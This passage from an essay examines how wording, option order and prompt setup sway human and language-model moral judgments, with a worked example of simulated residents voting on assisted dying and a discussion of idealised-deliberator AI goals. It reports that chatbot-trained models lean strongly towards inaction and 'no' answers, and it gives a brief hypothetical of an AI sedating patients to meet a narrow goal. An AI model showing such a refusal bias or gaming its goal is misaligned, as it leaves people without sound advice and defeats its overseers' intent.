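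In a population evenly split overall, a $d$ of 0.50 corresponds to about 60% approval under one wording and 40% under the other, and a $d$ of 0.22 to about 54% and 46%. The 72% and 22% in the original disease experiment correspond to a $d$ of roughly 1.3, so that experiment is a poor guide to the usual size of framing effects.

The average may not apply to the hospital either. About 85% of the effects that McDonald and colleagues analysed came from the disease problem or adaptations of it, in which most of the choices are between a certain outcome and a gamble, whereas the hospital's question involves no gamble. It's also safer to compare simulated and human effects in percentage points than in $d$. Simulated people often resemble one another too closely, which makes the standard deviation small and inflates $d$ even if approval changes by the same number of percentage points.

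Other irrelevant features have smaller effects on people. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis covering 9,672 participants, found that people favour the greater good slightly more often when they read a dilemma in a foreign language (0.23 standard deviations). Bad smells seem to matter less than many psychologists once claimed, according to an earlier meta-analysis that McDonald and colleagues cite. More broadly, the Experimental Philosophy Blog says that framing research has held up well, while research on priming by subtle cues has had spectacular failures to replicate. When an irrelevant passage about something unpleasant changes a small model's verdict, as in the experiments by Shaw and colleagues, little of the change therefore probably reflects how people respond.

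### How many people change their verdict?

We can't tell from an average shift of 20 percentage points how many individuals would have answered differently. Demaree-Cotton (2016) tried to estimate this number in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, a reply to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support.

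One of the experiments concerns a man who lies to a buyer about a likely defect in his car. Among participants who first read the version in which the buyer is a stranger, 88% judged the lie worse when the buyer was a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concludes from the difference that a random participant had a 22% chance of giving a different answer under the other order. Across 30 statistically significant effects from various studies, the average chance of giving the same answer was 80%, which Demaree-Cotton considers arguably reliable enough.

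Subtraction gives only the smallest number of people who could have changed, because it assumes that nobody moves against the general trend. If everyone has a fixed answer to each version, and shares $p$ and $q$ approve under the two versions, the share whose answer depends on the version lies between

$$|p-q| \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q)$$

For the lie about the car, this is anywhere from 22% to 46%. For the disease problem, it's from 50% to 94%.

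Some people do move against the trend. In another experiment from Demaree-Cotton's collection, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one prisoner to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the person with the gun was "you" and 53% when it was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, 28% would say yes for "you" and 31% for "Jim", which looks like almost no effect even though at least 30% of the answers depended on the version.

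Demaree-Cotton's average also leaves out the comparisons that found no significant effect, which makes people look more changeable than they are. These two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows whether they cancel out, so the 80% is a weak baseline for a model's flip rate. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, notes that framing can change how strongly someone holds a view even if the verdict stays the same.

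One way to measure how often framing changes a person's moral judgment is to give the same person both versions, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They tested four types of framing effect and concluded that the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments had become stronger. But people may remember their first answer and try to be consistent. A language model can answer each wording in a separate conversation with no memory of the other, so changes in its answers are easier to count than changes in a person's. Comparisons between groups of people who each read only one wording are more reliable.

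The experiment with "you" and "Jim" also shows that the human baseline depends on who is being simulated. In a faithful simulation, the framing would shift the judgments of a panel of moral philosophers in one direction and those of most panels of townspeople in the other. A model that showed the average human effect for every persona would be wrong about both groups.

### Does expertise protect people?

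Training in ethics seems to offer little protection against framing effects. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported an experiment in which philosophers and others judged pairs of cases in different orders. In one pair, someone either takes another person's life vest or fails to hand over their own. In other cases, someone kills one person, either as the means of saving several others or as a side effect of saving them. Afterwards, participants said whether killing as a means is generally worse than killing as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect holds. The table gives percentages from Demaree-Cotton's summary.

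| Group | Judged taking the vest and withholding it equivalent: taking first / withholding first | Accepted the principle: side-effect cases first / means cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 44 / 33 | 46 / 53 |
| Academics outside philosophy | 42 / 23 | 51 / 55 |
| Philosophers | 38 / 25 | 62 / 46 |
| Ethicists with a PhD | 38 / 17 | 59 / 40 |

In the life vest case, every group shifted in the same direction, and the ethicists shifted most. The order of the cases also changed how many philosophers accepted a general principle they had presumably met many times before. Neither the ethicists' 19-point gap on the principle nor the small gap among academics outside philosophy was statistically significant.

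A follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested whether reflection would help. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone causes the death of one. They then answered one problem that described outcomes as lives saved and a similar one that described them as deaths. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

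Wording and order both had substantial effects on the philosophers, no smaller than on the other academics. The enforced delay didn't reduce these effects. They were also no smaller among people who knew these problems, said they already had stable opinions about them, or considered themselves experts on them.

Other kinds of expertise may help. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports that gruesome descriptions of harm influenced judges and attorneys less than they influenced a comparison group. Judges and lawyers regularly have to set shocking descriptions aside, while philosophers rarely find out that the order of two examples affected their conclusions. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a simulated doctor such as Shirin ought to be less sensitive to wording than Tom, because that would depend on the wording and on what doctors practise.

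### The same dilemmas for people and models

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people and models most directly, in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In their first study, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to the same 22 dilemmas, on topics including medically assisted suicide, whistleblowing and saving water in a drought. The researchers prompted the models to emulate people's decisions or advise on them, so the results are more relevant to simulation than most research on models' moral views.

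The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so the principle that causing harm is worse than allowing it doesn't explain the result. A second study, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, found the same bias.

One set of questions separated helping others from taking action. A person hates their job, but it helps many people, and the question is either whether to quit or whether to stay. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required a change. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, as 404 Media reports in *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Nearly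 all of the models' 49-point difference is therefore in excess of the human effect, which is close to zero here.

The models also tended to answer "no", a tendency Huang later divided into several separate biases. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and at least twice that for the four models, ranging from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Newer models vary more, with biases from almost zero to 91 points in Huang's tests. These figures are only roughly comparable with the human 4.6 because the dilemmas differ, but a bias of 91 points is clearly much larger than the human one.

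Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version without that training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version of the same model trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases come from chatbot training and not from human writing, though the evidence is from one model family. If so, a panel of simulated residents would share these biases even if the people they represent did not.

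This matters for how the hospital's board describes the status quo. A bias towards inaction counts against assisted dying if residents must decide whether the hospital should start offering it, but in favour if they must decide whether the hospital should stop. Real residents may also give some weight to the existing arrangement, but the simulation could give it far more.

### Sensitive to different things

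Models can also shift their answers about as much as people do on average, but in response to different changes to a dilemma. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to rescue hostages. They rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways: by stating the benefit of breaking the rule explicitly, by describing the victims' suffering vividly, or by replacing strangers with someone close, such as the reader's family. Each model answered every version 60 times, with varied question formats and both orders of the options, so the results reflect the rewriting more than the question format or option order.

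Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were similar in size: 12.2 points when the victims were close to the reader, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits. In the models, however, explicit benefits had the largest average effect and closeness the smallest.

The human ranking is uncertain because each person saw only one version of each dilemma. If the versions were evenly distributed, about 33 people judged each one. By a rough calculation, the 3.9-point difference between closeness and explicit benefits is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

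Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether rewriting changed people's and models' verdicts most on the same dilemmas. They report rank correlations for six models, the best from each provider, and three kinds of rewriting. With 20 dilemmas, only 3 of the 18 correlations are high enough to distinguish from zero. Two are for OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small model that matched people's verdicts on the original dilemmas only 35% of the time. The third is for GPT-4o-mini, which matched them 65% of the time. Weak correlations are partly to be expected because the human shifts are so noisy, and they don't prove that models change their verdicts on the wrong dilemmas. But they show that agreement on one version of a question is poor evidence that a simulator will react to another version as people do.

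The hospital's board could measure the framing effect in the town by giving each wording to a separate, large random group of residents. With 200 people per wording, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, which might be as large as the effect itself. With 800 per wording, the margin is about 5 points.

### When matching people is no defence

Human sensitivity to framing doesn't excuse the same sensitivity in a simulation of an idealised deliberator. The verdict of a Margaret who has thought about assisted dying for a hundred years is supposed to carry authority because she has overcome the ordinary Margaret's errors. If two wordings describe the same policy and she approves of it under only one, at least one of her verdicts is mistaken. The human term in the excess should therefore be zero for her, so the whole framing effect counts against the simulation.

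The experiments with philosophers complicate this standard, because if experts are as sensitive to wording as everyone else, a realistic simulation of a thoughtful expert should be too. A model told that Margaret has read widely and reflected carefully might therefore reproduce the framing effect accurately. A simulated Margaret who didn't show the effect would meet the standard for an idealised deliberator, but no real expert's answers could confirm that her verdict was right.

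More reflection could still help. Fifteen seconds is a very short time, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman never put the two wordings of one problem side by side. Someone with much longer to think would surely notice that saving 200 out of 600 people means letting 400 die, and could ask which description had been influencing her.

Order effects have a possible justification that wording effects lack. Someone who has just judged it wrong to push a man in front of a trolley may notice that the next case is similar, and that can be a good reason to change their mind about it. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* discusses philosophers who cite order effects as evidence that people revise their moral views by reasoning about consistency. This could explain why an ordinary person's answers depend on the order of the cases. But an idealised deliberator could also revise her earlier answer, so her final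 view shouldn't depend on which case came first. The philosophers in the 2012 experiment gave their opinion of the general principle after seeing all the cases, and the order still made a difference of 16 points.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

All these comparisons depend on deciding which differences shouldn't matter. McDonald and colleagues required two versions to have the same expected outcomes. That isn't always enough, because readers may draw different conclusions from them. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, while "400 people will die" could mean at least 400, and anyone who reads them that way has a reason to respond differently.

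Changing "Jim" to "you" is another disputed case. Sinnott-Armstrong treats who acts as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because people know much more about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards than about Jim's. *A moral Turing test* uses "framing effect" even for the difference between pushing someone to their death and diverting a trolley, which many people regard as different acts. Sauter and Schirmer call their own changes morally relevant and leave open how sensitive a model should be to them. On their view, a model that ignored the difference between a stranger and a daughter might be wrong to do so.

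*Wording effects in moral judgments* found that people are readier to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words have different meanings, so swapping one for another can change the question, and a simulated resident who answers differently may be responding to that change in meaning. A different answer after reversing a pair of options is much easier to classify as a framing effect, because the question stays the same.

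*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which human biases a simulator should keep is itself an ethical choice, since many of them serve people well. A designer who wants to predict the town's opinion has little reason to remove any biases, but one who wants advice on what the hospital ought to do has to choose which to keep, and that choice can determine the verdict.

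The board could instead show the residents both wordings side by side and ask whether the difference should affect the decision. There is some reason to trust their answers. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case matter morally. But the residents may disagree. If Alan thinks the wordings differ in substance and Joyce doesn't, changing votes between wordings would express Alan's moral view but would be an error by Joyce's own standard. A single list of irrelevant differences for all six residents would therefore misclassify either Alan or Joyce.

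Asking an idealised Margaret whether the two wordings differ in a morally important way would be circular, because that is itself a moral question and the designer would have to choose a wording for it.

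## Can the influence of the setup be removed or averaged out?

A designer can cancel some effects of the setup, such as the bias toward whichever answer comes first, by running balanced versions of the prompt and averaging the votes. The effect of wording is harder to average out because nobody has a complete list of possible wordings. Designers can also use real people's answers to correct for wording, but only on questions that people can answer.

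### Swapping the options

The easiest remedy is to ask each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and average the answers. Wasson and colleagues call this standard practice. Suppose listing an answer first adds one point to its score, and Tom would approve 73% of the time without this effect. He approves 88% of the time when "yes" is listed first and 50% when "no" is. The average is 69%, close to his original 73%.

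If a model is biased towards the word "no", swapping does not remove that bias. Nor does it remove the preference for agreeing, which Huang found even in models with balanced yes-or-no answers. Free-text answers avoid the influence of answer words and labels, but the wording of the question can still affect them.

Reversing the rating scale of a moral questionnaire can change a model's scores. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses the midpoint of the two sets of scores because nothing shows which is closer to the model's actual profile. It does this only for models that engage with the questions under both scales, since averaging a real answer with a meaningless one gives a meaningless result.

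Removing one bias at a time can make another worse. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied the order of the sets, the order of the labels, whether the labels were letters or symbols, whether the question said "closer" or "farther", and whether it asked for an explanation. Combining these five choices gave 32 prompts for each of 180 triplets.

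GPT-4 chose the option listed first 63% of the time, and "B" over "C" 74% of the time. Replacing the letters with symbols nearly removed the label preference, but GPT-4 then chose the first option 73% of the time, up from 54%. In a follow-up, telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference, while telling Llama 3.1 the same thing reversed and strengthened its order effect. Asking the residents to ignore the order of the options therefore can't replace changing the order.

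### Averaging over many prompts

The least biased prompts differed between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so Brucks and Toubia advise against searching for one neutral prompt. They recommend running all 32 prompts and taking the majority answer. They had drawn the two competing sets at random, so an unbiased model should choose each about half the time. The most biased single prompts led to the same set being chosen every time. The majority answer across all 32 prompts was that set 50.01% of the time for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1.

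This result was close to guaranteed because each set appeared equally often in each position and under each label. Even a model that always picked the first option would have chosen each set half the time. Brucks and Toubia acknowledge that a coin flip would also be unbiased. In a further experiment with single words, they found that averaging made GPT-4's answers more accurate. They judged accuracy by a rough independent measure of how similar the words were, but no such measure exists for whether a hospital should offer assisted dying.

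Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had already averaged over question forms for moral questions. They gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios, each in six forms (three question templates, with the two possible actions in both orders). Their measure of how strongly a model prefers action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \sum_z w_z\,P(a \mid z)$$

where $P(a \mid z)$ is the probability that the model chooses the action under question form $z$, and the weights $w_z$ add up to 1. They gave all six forms equal weight.

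A resident whose approval averages 50% across the six forms may be undecided, splitting evenly under every form, or may have a verdict that depends entirely on the form, always approving under three and never under the other three. Scherrer and colleagues therefore report consistency between forms separately from uncertainty within each form. Three small OpenAI models had low uncertainty within each form but were inconsistent between forms, even on scenarios where one action was clearly better.

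Missing answers also affect the average. If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario under a particular question form, Scherrer and colleagues entered 0.5, so a model that often refused to answer would look undecided.

### Four wordings and one average

Averaging over order is straightforward because two options have only two orders, but the number of possible wordings has no natural limit. Suppose the designer tries four wordings of the hospital's question, and the residents' approval is 80%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The table shows what happens to the average when the designer's list changes slightly.

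| Wordings in the average | Approval under each (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 80, 70, 60, 20 | 57.5 |
| Without the fourth | 80, 70, 60 | 70 |
| A second copy of the fourth replaces the first | 20, 70, 60, 20 | 42.5 |

A designer could arrive at any of these lists in good faith. One might not think of the fourth wording, while another might write two versions of it. The median also depends on the list, since it would be 65%, 70% and 40% respectively.

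The first three wordings average 70%, so if the fourth has weight $w$ and the others share the rest equally, average approval is $70 - 50w$ percent. The panel approves the policy on average if the fourth wording gets less than 40% of the weight and rejects it if that wording gets more. More runs cannot determine the right weight. If the first three are all variants of "offer assisted dying" and only the fourth mentions ending a life, the designer might reasonably average within each description, then average the two results. That gives 45%, so the panel would reject the policy on the same data.

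Scherrer and colleagues say that the analyst is responsible for choosing the weights and that different weights can lead to different conclusions. Ideally the weights would reflect how people ask the question, but the researchers consider that hard to establish. The hospital's designer could at least have a supporter and an opponent of the policy each write half of the wordings, so that they don't depend on the designer's own imagination.

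### Adding residents or runs

A larger panel doesn't average out the effect of a wording, because one wording tends to move many residents in the same direction. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, showed this with simulated shoppers. Each shopper read a customer's remark about wanting to buy sneakers and said whether they would be interested too. The researchers split 50 paraphrases of the remark in half and compared the two halves as if they described different products.

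A common statistical test that treats the shoppers as independent should find a difference in at most about 5% of such comparisons. With five paraphrases per side and a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, it found a difference in 20% of comparisons with 10 shoppers and 59% with 50. Adding shoppers made the false result more likely because the test counted the same accidental effect of wording again for each shopper. A test that compared wordings instead of shoppers found a difference in only 4% of comparisons with 10 shoppers and 7% with 50.

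The variances used for the setup share show where the effort should go. If a panel of $N$ residents answers $M$ randomly chosen wordings $R$ times each, the variance of the error in its average approval is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{setup}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{chance}}}{NMR}$$

Only more wordings reduce the first term. In the earlier example where the wording has most of the influence, the setup variance is 0.09, the chance variance is 0.15 and there is no interaction. If six residents each answer one wording 50 times, the typical error is about 30 percentage points. If they each answer each of ten wordings five times, the total is still 300 votes, but the typical error is about 10 points.

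Helm and Priebe likewise recommend spending a fixed budget on more wordings before more runs or personas. They also found that the choice of model could reverse a result. Shoppers simulated by the smaller Mistral model, which has 8 billion parameters, preferred sneakers, while those simulated by a Qwen model of the same size preferred boots.

### Fixing the setup in advance

Writing down the setup before seeing any votes prevents the designer from choosing, perhaps unknowingly, whichever version gives the expected verdict. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much freedom a designer would otherwise have. The first of two studies simulated 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins created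 252 setups, nearly all defensible, by varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the model answered the items together or separately.

The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real participants, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The simulated correlations covered that whole range even at temperature zero, where outputs vary least by chance. No single setup was best, because setups that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. Setups that ranked the participants more accurately tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation.

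The real correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them at random into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the typical gap between simulated and real correlations (0.26). This uncertainty makes it hard to tell which setups were wrong, but it doesn't explain why their results differed so much from one another.

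The second study repeated part of a well-known simulation of American voters with 66 setups, 53 of which produced enough usable answers. Cummins compared how survey answers were associated with one another in the simulation and in real people. The correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the setup, compared with 0.72 in the original study. A researcher who tried only one setup could have concluded that the method works well or barely works.

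Committing to a setup in advance is less effective if the designer has already experimented with the same model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers register their prompts, settings and rules for unreadable answers, then run the study on a model released afterwards. They must describe the eligible models precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether a new release qualifies. The procedure relies on the observation that a prompt tuned to push one model towards a desired result often fails on another.

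Neither form of registration removes the setup's influence. If the hospital's designer commits to the wording that gives 20% approval, the board receives a rejection. Nobody has manipulated the result, but three other wordings would have led to approval.

### Checking against real people

A designer can also choose the setup that best matches human answers. Cummins suggests using half of the human data to choose a setup and the other half to test it. In the first study, the chosen setup missed the real correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose it and by 0.381 in the other half. In the second study, which had 500 respondents, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The first study had forty-odd people per half, probably too few to distinguish a good setup from one that matched by chance.

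The human data also has to fit the intended use. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that a match on some questions doesn't justify replacing people on others. The model may have seen the tested questions in training, or its errors may be related to what is being studied. If a simulator slightly overstates support among religious people and understates it among everyone else, its overall average can be right while its estimate of how faith affects support is wrong. The paper cites a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate still biased an estimate by roughly 30%.

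A simulated discussion can match a real one on one measure and still differ on another. In Flechtner's comparison, simulated discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for debate quality, close to the 2.98 for a real deliberation, although their views were much less diverse. Jang and colleagues compared their simulation of the South Korean reactor panel with the real one at each stage and found that it already failed to match the first survey, before any agent had spoken. A designer who compares only the final votes can't tell whether a mismatch began in the personas or in the discussion.

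Hullman and colleagues prefer to use human answers to correct the simulation, which they call statistical calibration. In its simplest form, the designer polls a random sample of the town and simulates both those people and a larger group of residents:

$$\text{corrected approval} = \text{simulated approval in the large group} + (\text{real} - \text{simulated approval in the sample})$$

Suppose 72% of 5,000 simulated residents approve. In a sample of 200 real people, 55% approve, but 70% of their simulated counterparts do. The simulation is 15 points too high in that sample, so the corrected figure is 72 − 15 = 57%. If a different prompt raised simulated approval by 10 points in both groups, the corrected figure would be 82 − 25, which is still 57%, so the average effect of the setup cancels even if the designer never noticed it.

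The correction leaves in place the effect of wording on people, since the 55% is the response to whatever question the poll asked. It also applies to the town's average and can't show how Margaret would vote. It improves on the poll of 200 only if the simulation predicts differences between individuals reasonably well, which most of the simulations discussed so far did not. Cummins asks why researchers who need human data anyway wouldn't put their effort into collecting more of it. That seems like the right question for a board that could ask its six residents directly.

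### Reporting the spread

When no human answers are available, the designer can still show how much the verdict varies. The board would learn that approval ranged from 20% to 80% across the four wordings and exceeded half under three of them, rather than just seeing a figure of 57.5%. A specification curve shows this variation for many setups by plotting their results from lowest to highest and marking which choices produced each one. Cummins recommends using one in simulation studies.

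Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied this method to simulated American voters, using six models and 600 setups on three survey questions. The difference between simulated partisans had the same direction in 95% of setups on two questions and 83% on the third. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16% of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. A designer therefore can't use results from one topic to decide which choices to vary on another.

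Like an average, a range depends on which setups are included. Without the fourth wording, the reported range would be 60% to 80%. But a reader who sees the individual results can notice that none of the three remaining wordings mentions death, which they couldn't learn from an average of 70%.

### When every setup gives the same majority

If a majority of the residents approve of the policy in every setup the designer tries, by margins too wide to be likely due to chance, the board knows that the choice among those setups doesn't decide the outcome. The setup may still have a large effect on the level of approval, which could vary from 60% to 95% without changing the majority.

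How far agreement among the tested setups generalizes to others depends on how many the designer tried and how they chose them. If half of all acceptable setups would reverse the majority, four chosen at random would still all show a majority in favour about 6% of the time. If twenty chosen at random all agreed, the designer could rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than about 14% of acceptable setups would reverse the majority. Twenty paraphrases by one author don't meet the assumption of random selection, because they are more like a few setups repeated many times.

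The designer also has to vary the choices together. In Brucks and Toubia's experiment, the size of the order effect depended on the labels, so a verdict could stay the same when either the order or the labels change but flip when both do. Individual votes can also change while the majority stays the same, since Joyce and Tom might swap votes with every rewording.

A verdict that stays the same across setups can still misrepresent the people being simulated. For example, a simulator that always gives the same answer would pass every one of these tests. Crainic and colleagues found that the partisan difference persisted across most setups, but on the questions they considered well posed, it was about twice as large as in real voters.

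Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies train them in similar ways. In 2023, four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all clearly preferred, on average across Scherrer's six question forms, to refuse a terminally ill mother's request for help to end her life. Three years later, Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured breaking the rule in Huang's dilemma about assisted suicide. The two dilemmas differ in their details, but a designer in 2023 could easily have mistaken the models' agreement for a fact about the moral question.

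### A protocol for a simulated panel

1. Before collecting any votes, write down the personas, the facts of the case, the acceptable setups, and the rules for ties and refusals. Any later departure from this document shows where the results may have influenced the choice of setup.
2. Run one unchanged setup at least 20 times to measure the noise floor.
3. Ask a few questions on which the residents' own recorded views clearly differ. This detects a simulator that ignores the personas.
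4. Ask whether each resident approves and whether they oppose, with the options in both orders. This reveals a pull towards a word or a position. Repeat some of the questions with neutral labels and in free text to detect a preference for agreeing.
5. Have people on both sides of the issue write at least ten wordings, and use each a few times instead of using one very often. Large gaps between wordings reveal a framing effect. Show the wordings to someone else as well, who may think that some of them ask different questions.
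6. Present each person's facts both as a list and as a story, keeping the facts the same. A change of vote is an effect of persona format.
7. If the residents discuss the question, rotate the speaking order to detect the influence of the first speaker. Run some panels in which nobody sees the others' turns, to find out how far the votes drift without any exchange of views.
8. Repeat the study with a model from another company, which shows whether the verdict is specific to the first. If there are too many combinations of all these choices to run, draw several dozen at random, so that effects which appear only in combination have a chance to show up.
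9. Where possible, put the same question to a random sample of real people and compare the results at every stage. This is the only step that can detect an error shared by all the setups.
10. Report each resident's approval under each setup, the highest and lowest panel results, and how many setups produced each majority. Votes that change between residents while the total stays the same will then be visible.

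## What does sensitivity to the setup mean for the verdicts of idealised deliberators?

A designer who simulates the town's residents can compare the results with a poll. That check isn't possible for an idealised resident who has thought about assisted dying for a hundred years, yet several proposals give the conclusions of such hypothetical people more weight than any poll has. Some proposals use these conclusions to set the goal of a powerful AI system, and others use them to define what is good for a person. If a conclusion would have been different under another setup, it's unclear why anyone should follow it.

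### Goals defined by a hypothetical conclusion

Someone who tries to write down everything an AI system should care about will probably leave something out. An AI told only to keep a hospital's patients free of pain could comply by sedating them all. Indirect normativity is meant to avoid the need for such a list. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

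Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this idea into a precise goal. In outline, the proposal has four steps:

1. Record how a real person responds to what they see and hear, and define a model of the person as the simplest program that fits the record.
2. Imagine that program in a virtual environment that is good for thinking, with a computer and a very long time to deliberate.
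3. Let whatever the simulated person finally outputs define a score for how well things have gone.
4. Give the AI the goal of making that score as high as possible.

The simulation would take far too much computing power to run, so the AI would have to reason about the result without seeing it, as people can to some extent. Someone who has met Margaret once can be fairly confident that a century of thought wouldn't make her want to burn down the hospital, even if they can't guess what she would conclude about assisted dying. Christiano doesn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

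*Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version. For any possible world $w$,

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after an idealised process of reflection}$$

and the AI should choose the action with the highest expected $U$.

A related proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is based on what everyone would want. As Yudkowsky describes it in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an extremely advanced AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, and understood themselves perfectly, but only to the extent that most of them would want the same things. Leike (2023) proposed building towards this with language models, so that AI systems would have some basis for deciding, for example, what to tell someone who asks about abortion.

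### Ideal advisers

Moral philosophers had similar ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. An article on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, traces them to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, Sidgwick considered the view that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of everything they could do. This view handles cases where people want something out of ignorance. For example, someone may want to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water, but they would stop wanting to if they knew.

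But a fully informed person doesn't desire everything that is good for an uninformed one. Someone who already knows when a film starts, for example, has no wish to look up the time. In his 1986 version, Peter Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Connie Rosati called such views ideal adviser theories. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends theories of this general kind as a promising approach to giving AI systems values.

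In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the underlying view idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable in itself, relative to a person, if and only if that person would have certain attitudes towards it, such as desiring or endorsing it, after some idealisation procedure, and it is valuable *because* they would have those attitudes. If the idealised person merely detected value that already existed, one could in principle judge the procedure by how often it detected value correctly. But on Carlsmith's definition there is no independent answer to check the procedure against, because its output determines what is valuable.

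The choice of idealisation procedure matters partly because idealisation does more than correct factual mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it's an unconscious robot. Learning this is enough to change his mind. But Carlsmith also describes Giovanni, who believes that it's wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it's fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. These beliefs conflict, and Giovanni can't work out which one to give up just by learning more about suits or children. An idealisation procedure has to resolve such conflicts, and different procedures may resolve them differently.

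### One person, many idealised selves

In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel raised what the article by crazy88 and a co-author calls the "too many voices" objection. People's outlooks change over time, so a person has a different idealised self for each stage of life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Margaret's idealised self from before her husband fell ill might oppose assisted dying, while the one from after his death might support it. Picking one self seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing them against each other.

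Sobel also doubted that a single adviser could take in all the relevant information. He argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel worried that this adviser might no longer be able to judge the lives fairly, or might go insane. The adviser might also become so used to perfection that the original person's limited life no longer seemed worth living.

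Even if the designer idealises Margaret as she is today, the result may depend on what happens during the process. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. Whether the idealised self should read the novel depends on which view is right, and that is the kind of question idealisation was supposed to answer. Reading the same books in a different order may also leave two people with different values.

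Letting the person choose the procedure does not solve the problem. Carlsmith points out that people's present attitudes to procedures conflict as much as their other attitudes do, and that treating those attitudes as final would make it impossible for people to be mistaken about procedures. Asking the idealised self to choose is circular. The idealised self's endorsement of the procedure that produced it is not enough either, because a successfully brainwashed person would also endorse the brainwashing.

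*Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) gives the example of Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. One fully informed and coherent version of Greenie is a marine biologist, another is an investment banker who funds green technology, and a third is an eco-terrorist. Horne considers choosing whichever ideal self is closest to the actual one. But several may be equally close, and the point of idealising was to correct the actual self's ignorance and confusion.

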